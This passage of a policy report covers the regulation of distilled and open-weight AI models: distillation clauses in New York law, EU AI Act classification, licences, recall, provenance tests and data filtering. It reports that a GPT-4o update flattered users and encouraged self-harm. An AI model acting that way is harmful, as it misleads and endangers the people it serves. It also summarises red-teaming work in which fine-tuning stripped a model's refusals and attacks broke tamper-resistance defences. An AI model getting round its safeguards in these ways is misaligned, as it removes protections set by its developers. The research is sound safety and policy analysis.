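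The teacher's developer can see repeated requests that focus on one skill across many accounts, while the student's weights may show little about where its training data came from. A regulator that wanted to treat distilled models differently would therefore often have to rely on accusations from the teacher's developer, which is a competitor.

### New York's short-lived clause on distillation

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models explicitly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of those, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

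The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition excluded reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader, which is not supervised learning. It also excluded a student as large as its teacher, and outsiders often don't know how large a closed model is. A student of a student would not count either, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 definition. The Act did not explain how to decide whether the two models' capabilities were similar.

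The cost threshold excluded still more. It covered only the final training run, not the cost of generating the teacher's answers. DeepSeek's largest student, with 70 billion parameters, would have cost about $6,000 to distil at the chip rental price assumed earlier. The threshold was $5 million, roughly 800 times as much.

The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that the Act extended to smaller models derived from large ones but narrowed the range of developers it covered. In practice, the clause would mostly have applied to large companies distilling their own models, and not to a start-up that distilled someone else's.

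The original Act also required the teacher's developer to describe in its safety protocol how it would test whether others could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement was arguably more useful than the clause on students, because the developer could act on the results by limiting what its service disclosed or watching for suspicious requests.

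Neither provision survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that the amendments removed the clause on distillation. The clause is still absent from the text reproduced in November 2026 in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. From 1 January 2027, New York will define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California does.

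That total includes later modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The argument that the teacher is such a model is weak, since the developer did not modify the teacher. On the more natural reading, even a student distilled from the world's most capable model is outside both states' laws if its own training, including that of any base model, stayed below 10^26 operations.

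### Classifying students by what they can do

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if training it took little compute, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark results, the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the number of business users, so the Commission can designate a distilled model without proving that it was distilled.

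Designation takes effect more slowly than a compute threshold because officials must first find and assess the model, and the provider's additional duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Act also places a model in the stricter class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. The provider of such a student would then have the additional duties without any decision by the Commission. But according to the Commission's guidelines, a provider currently has to notify it only if the model has crossed the 10^25 threshold or the provider knows that it will, or if the provider's changes to a model that already poses systemic risk meet, or will meet, the one-third criterion. A student could therefore belong in the stricter class without its provider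 having to notify the Commission. A provider that believed its model fell slightly short of the leading ones would have little reason to raise the question.

#### Should the student inherit the teacher's class?

Hacker and Holweg suggest presuming that a distilled model has the same generality and capabilities as its teacher, "barring evidence to the contrary", if the teacher is above a compute threshold. The presumption would also cover models built in other ways to mimic such a teacher. The developer, who can test the student most easily, would have to show that it was weaker, so the Commission would not have to prove how capable it is.

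The presumption would change very little for R1's students. Pre-training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1 is itself below the systemic-risk threshold. The students would inherit only general-purpose status, which their Qwen and Llama bases already had.

It would matter more if a firm trained the same small Qwen model on 800,000 answers from Llama 3.1 405B. The distilled model would probably remain far weaker than its teacher, as R1's smallest distilled model did, but the law would initially presume that it posed systemic risk. The firm could rebut this presumption with a few standard benchmarks at little cost. That is a reasonable demand on a company, but it could deter students and hobbyists who make such models in large numbers and may not know about the presumption.

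Hacker and Holweg's wording may already exclude the weakest students, because it describes a distilled model as "basically inheriting" the teacher's capabilities. If a regulator had to establish that a student inherited those capabilities before applying the presumption, the presumption would never cover a student that learned only the teacher's style. But the regulator would have to test the student first, so the presumption would save it very little work.

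Specialist students are harder to classify. Suppose a firm distils only a teacher's knowledge of virology into a small model. The student fails most general benchmarks, which is good evidence that it does not match the teacher overall, but it may still help someone make a dangerous virus nearly as much as the teacher would. Average scores should not be enough to rebut the presumption here. The firm would also need to show that the student is weaker in the particular dangerous capabilities that put the teacher in the stricter class.

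The presumption also needs a minimum amount of distillation. Otherwise, a developer whose web data included a few thousand answers from a leading model might have to prove that its own model was not equally capable. But a developer could avoid the presumption by staying just below the minimum, or by using the teacher to grade answers rather than write them. A developer could also distill a model secretly and deny it, so the presumption would apply mostly to developers who were open about their methods.

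## What control remains after open-weight release?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have released a corrected version but could not have changed or deleted the copies people already had.

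### Approval conditions that depend on contact

A developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can refuse jobs, monitor use, and patch or withdraw the result. Casper and colleagues note that developers still can't reliably detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised. But a developer that accepts such a job can still act once it discovers the mistake.

The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. The user can even switch off any filter supplied with the model, because the filter is a separate program. This is a problem for approval because regulators often attach conditions that continue after sale.

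| Condition | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The developer changes the model for everyone | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Incident reports | The developer has usage records and customer accounts | The developer depends on users, researchers and the press |
| Suspension | The developer stops the service | The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work |
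| Recall | The developer ends all access | The developer cannot retrieve or disable copies |
| Limits on use | The developer can refuse or ban customers | The developer has only its licence |

Safer versions of an open-weight model still help users who choose to install them. A hospital will probably do so, but someone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old file indefinitely. The safer version therefore reaches the users who were least likely to misuse the model.

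Incident reporting works less well because a harmful derivative may be several steps removed from the original and have a different name. Some duties become pointless. The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, but reporting theft serves no purpose when anyone may download the weights.

A regulator could instead impose conditions before publication. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer starts with a hosted service or a small group of users and publishes the weights later. The developer can then see how people use the model while there is still time to change the release plan. Staged release is less informative about deliberate misuse, because an attacker who expects the weights in six months has good reason to wait.

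### What a licence can do

The developer's licence is supposed to accompany every copy of the weights. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets recipients use and change the model for almost any purpose if they keep the required notices. A restrictive licence also forbids certain uses. For example, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes the licence for Google's Gemma models, which rules out sexually explicit chatbots and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the agreement.

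Permissive licences are more common among leading models, covering 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the model families without restrictions on behaviour. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' documentation pages don't mention it.

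A licence restriction gives the developer grounds to sue and gives a hosting company a reason to remove a derivative, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from breaking it. It probably has the most effect on established companies, whose lawyers read licences, and the least on someone who intends to commit a crime with the model.

#### Does copyright protect weights?

Restrictive licences also rest on uncertain law. Copyright protects human creative choices, whereas a training program sets a model's weights. Developers choose the data, the design and the training method, but it is unsettled whether those choices are enough for copyright to protect the weights.

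Whether copyright protects model weights matters most for people who receive the model from someone other than its developer. Suppose a firm accepts the Gemma licence, fine-tunes the model and uploads the result under an MIT licence. A second firm downloads it in good faith. If copyright protects the weights, Google can act against the second firm, because the first could not grant rights it didn't have. Without copyright, Google may have only a contract with the first firm, and the second never agreed to it.

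The Commission describes open-source licensing as making use of copyright, so its guidelines seem to assume that copyright can protect a model. Even if courts agree, they will have to decide which derivatives it covers. A fine-tuned copy is a fairly easy case. A merged model containing a small contribution from each of ten others is harder, and a distilled student may contain none of the teacher's weights.

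The developer must also discover the breach, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the cost. A company that published its model to attract users may be reluctant to sue them.

#### Restrictions that disappear

Derivatives often lose the original licence terms within the first few steps. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In roughly 48,000 of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative (about 15%), the two had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones, or to ones that require derivatives to stay open. When Gemma derivatives changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions.

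Restrictions disappear more often when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. They kept licences written specially for AI models, which often restrict use, in only 0.4% of cases.

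These figures don't prove that a third of the projects broke the law. If a project puts its own code under a permissive licence and downloads the model separately, a court might find that it never relicensed the model. Much of the problem also looks like carelessness, since a tool built by Jewitt and colleagues found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. But a regulator that relied on use restrictions to keep a model safe would be relying on terms that many developers don't pass on.

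### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act relieves open-source developers of some duties, on the theory that publishing a model makes it transparent. If the model poses no systemic risk, its provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. Open-source providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, since the weights reveal little about either.

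To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It must also let recipients release derivatives on different terms, including closed terms, so the exemption can cover an original model whose derivatives are secret.

The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences fail on the second ground, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

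Safety restrictions are allowed only if they are proportionate, rest on objective criteria and cover uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on developing weapons would probably qualify. Gemma's ban on sexually explicit chatbots is harder to defend on those grounds, at least when the chatbots are for consenting adults. A developer that tries to keep more control over an ordinary model can therefore lose the exemption.

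The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must meet all the ordinary duties as well as those in Article 55. This fits the reason for the exemption, because publishing weights can make a model easier to study but doesn't show that anyone has assessed its dangers. A developer of such a model therefore has no exemption to lose by adding use restrictions.

A licence can also shift the provider's duties to someone else. If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, the Commission won't treat the developer as the provider there. A firm that nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider instead, even if it hasn't changed the model, and it may know very little about how the developer trained it.

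### Can the Commission recall published weights?

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act does not specify how a provider could recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

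The EU AI Act defines recall for AI systems, not models, as measures aimed at getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. By analogy, the provider of an open-weight model could remove the file from its own page, ask repositories and cloud companies to do the same, and warn the users it knows about. These steps would not affect private copies.

A recall would still have some effect, particularly on the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so most people use one through a hosting company, which authorities can find. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at the same precision and runs on a laptop, where authorities are less likely to find it. Recalls of physical products also miss many items, but their owners can't quickly make more of them, as they could with a model's weights.

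The Commission may also have nobody to whom it can address an order about a derivative, because most modifiers don't count as providers under the one-third test. The original provider can stop distributing its own version but has no control over the modified one. On the Commission's reading, the repository isn't the provider either when somebody else uploads the model.

#### What "continuous" mitigation can mean

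Once the weights are public, the developer can only partly fulfil its continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It can still try newly discovered attacks on its own copy and test the most popular derivatives. But if it finds a serious danger, it can do little more than warn people, offer a safer version and hold back the next model.

Signatories to the code of practice agree to use safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, and to take account of how they release the model. Their commitments to protect the weights from theft end when they publish the weights. The code also lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to unacceptable risk, but it gives no method for recalling downloaded copies. The provider of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of its mitigation before release.

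### Finding the derivatives

Anyone who wants to warn the users of a faulty model must first find its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues traced one family descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, with 147 members across five generations. The original had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. The rest of the family descended from just two of those fine-tunes.

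Such family trees depend on what uploaders declare, so they miss derivatives that were never uploaded or whose origin was hidden. Documentation also gets thinner with each generation, so a regulator would learn least about the models furthest from the one it had tested. A derivative's description averages about half the length of its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have text marked as automatically generated.

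#### Testing where a model came from

Researchers can also test whether one model derives from another by comparing their outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to a suspected derivative, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, and count how often the suspect's next token matches each of the others'. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 60% of prompts and with no unrelated model on more than 35%, it is probably a derivative. The test doesn't need the weights, so it also works on a model available only through a company's interface.

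The test found 80–90% of the derivatives among more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. That is good enough to start an investigation, but the 90–95% figure depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested.

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 models, of which 1,000 derive from a faulty original. If the test detects 85% of the derivatives and 92% of its flags are correct, it identifies 850 derivatives, misses 150 and wrongly flags about 74 other models. If only 100 of the 10,000 were derivatives, the same detection and false-positive rates would yield 85 correct flags and about 81 wrong ones, so almost half of the flags would be wrong.

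The test also works less well after heavy fine-tuning, and Nikolić and colleagues did not design it to catch someone who disguises a model. A newer method, in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), returns a set of possible ancestors that should include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level. The method suits merged models, which have several parents. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights before release, but making the mark harder to remove may also make it easier to notice.

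Provenance tests are more useful for tracing unintentional problems than for catching criminals. If a hospital supplier has unknowingly built a product on a faulty model, a test could reveal the connection. But the test requires access to the derivative, and it identifies the parent model, not the person who modified it.

### Testing likely derivatives before release

A developer has little control over a model after releasing its weights, so it can try to find out beforehand what others could make from the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a proper assessment of an open-weight release includes a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious person could feasibly make. The Commission's view that a provider can't foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold suggests that the provider should consider at least some modifications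 below that threshold.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI carried out such an assessment of gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

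The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on all but one of the company's own tests, where it won by one point. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of an open-weight DeepSeek model. Cybersecurity training helped very little. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints.

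OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues admit that a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models. Those models may therefore be more dangerous than the comparison suggests, which would make gpt-oss look better relative to them but increase the concern about open-weight models as a whole.

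The result applies to one model from 2025, and o3 is now far behind the leading models, so a new release needs its own assessment. Few developers seem to make one. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Making models harder to misuse

A developer can also try to make the weights resist modification, but most attempts have failed. Fine-tuning easily weakens refusals, as the earlier experiments showed, and training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge hasn't worked much better. Casper and colleagues report that defences often withstand thousands of training steps in their inventors' tests, but only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests to make such claims comparable, and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 models.

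Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which texts related to biological threats had been filtered out. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably harm other abilities. The filtered models remained poor at answering questions about biological threats through 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier methods.

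Filtering also protected against accidents. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of the older safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This would help with the many people who modify a model without meaning to make it more dangerous and never test whether they have.

The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The hostile fine-tuning used about one part in 1,800 of the original training tokens and took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be a larger obstacle, since the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. But they don't know how much of that cost a real attacker could avoid.

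A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard prevented this at first, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. The models were also much weaker than today's leading ones.

Results since then are encouraging but come from even smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only 30 times less compute. Both methods worked better on larger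 models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during the original training. For a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

OpenAI had less success with a milder approach, roughly halving the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training. The model did about as well on biology as a comparable one trained without that reduction. The details of the filter evidently matter, so a regulator shouldn't give a developer credit merely for filtering its data.

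Filtering is also better at removing specialist facts than at changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop models from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Filtering would be difficult to use against hacking, because finding and repairing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them.

### Should developers answer for what others make?

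It is reasonable to argue that developers should be responsible for derivatives they could foresee. Anyone who publishes a capable model today can foresee that people will remove its refusals, since thousands of public models have already been modified this way. The developer is the only party that can decide not to publish, and often the only one that a regulator or an injured person can find. If it bears no responsibility for misuse, it has less reason to pay for filtering or to delay a release.

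Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models in early 2025, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Opponents reply that such responsibility would end open release. Enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard, so a developer liable for every foreseeable misuse could protect itself only by keeping its weights private. California's SB 1047 drew this objection even though it asked only for reasonable care. Universities and small companies would probably stop publishing weights first, because they could not afford the testing or the lawsuits. Much useful work would stop too. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

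They can also argue that the public would get little in return. If an equally capable model is already available, an attacker will use that one. A rule in Europe or California would not remove weights that people have already downloaded, and a fine based on turnover would have little effect on a foreign developer with no business there. The gpt-oss comparison supports this argument for that release, since similar biology abilities were already available to anyone.

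The argument is much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level. It can also mislead when applied to a series of releases, which Wallace and colleagues warn could reach that level even if each model was only slightly more capable than the last.

The burden on developers depends on what "responsible" means. A duty to test likely derivatives and publish the results would be a small expense for a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It would be a heavy one for a university that releases a small model, though a small model is also less likely to help anyone cause a catastrophe. Liability for all the harm that any derivative causes would be much closer to a ban on open-weight release.

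Research on filtering suggests that developers can make a model harder to misuse by leaving specialist knowledge of biological weapons out of its training data. They have no comparable way to keep a model from helping hackers. A regulator that required this would stop the release of many useful coding models, while filtering out biological weapons knowledge might take only a little extra computation.
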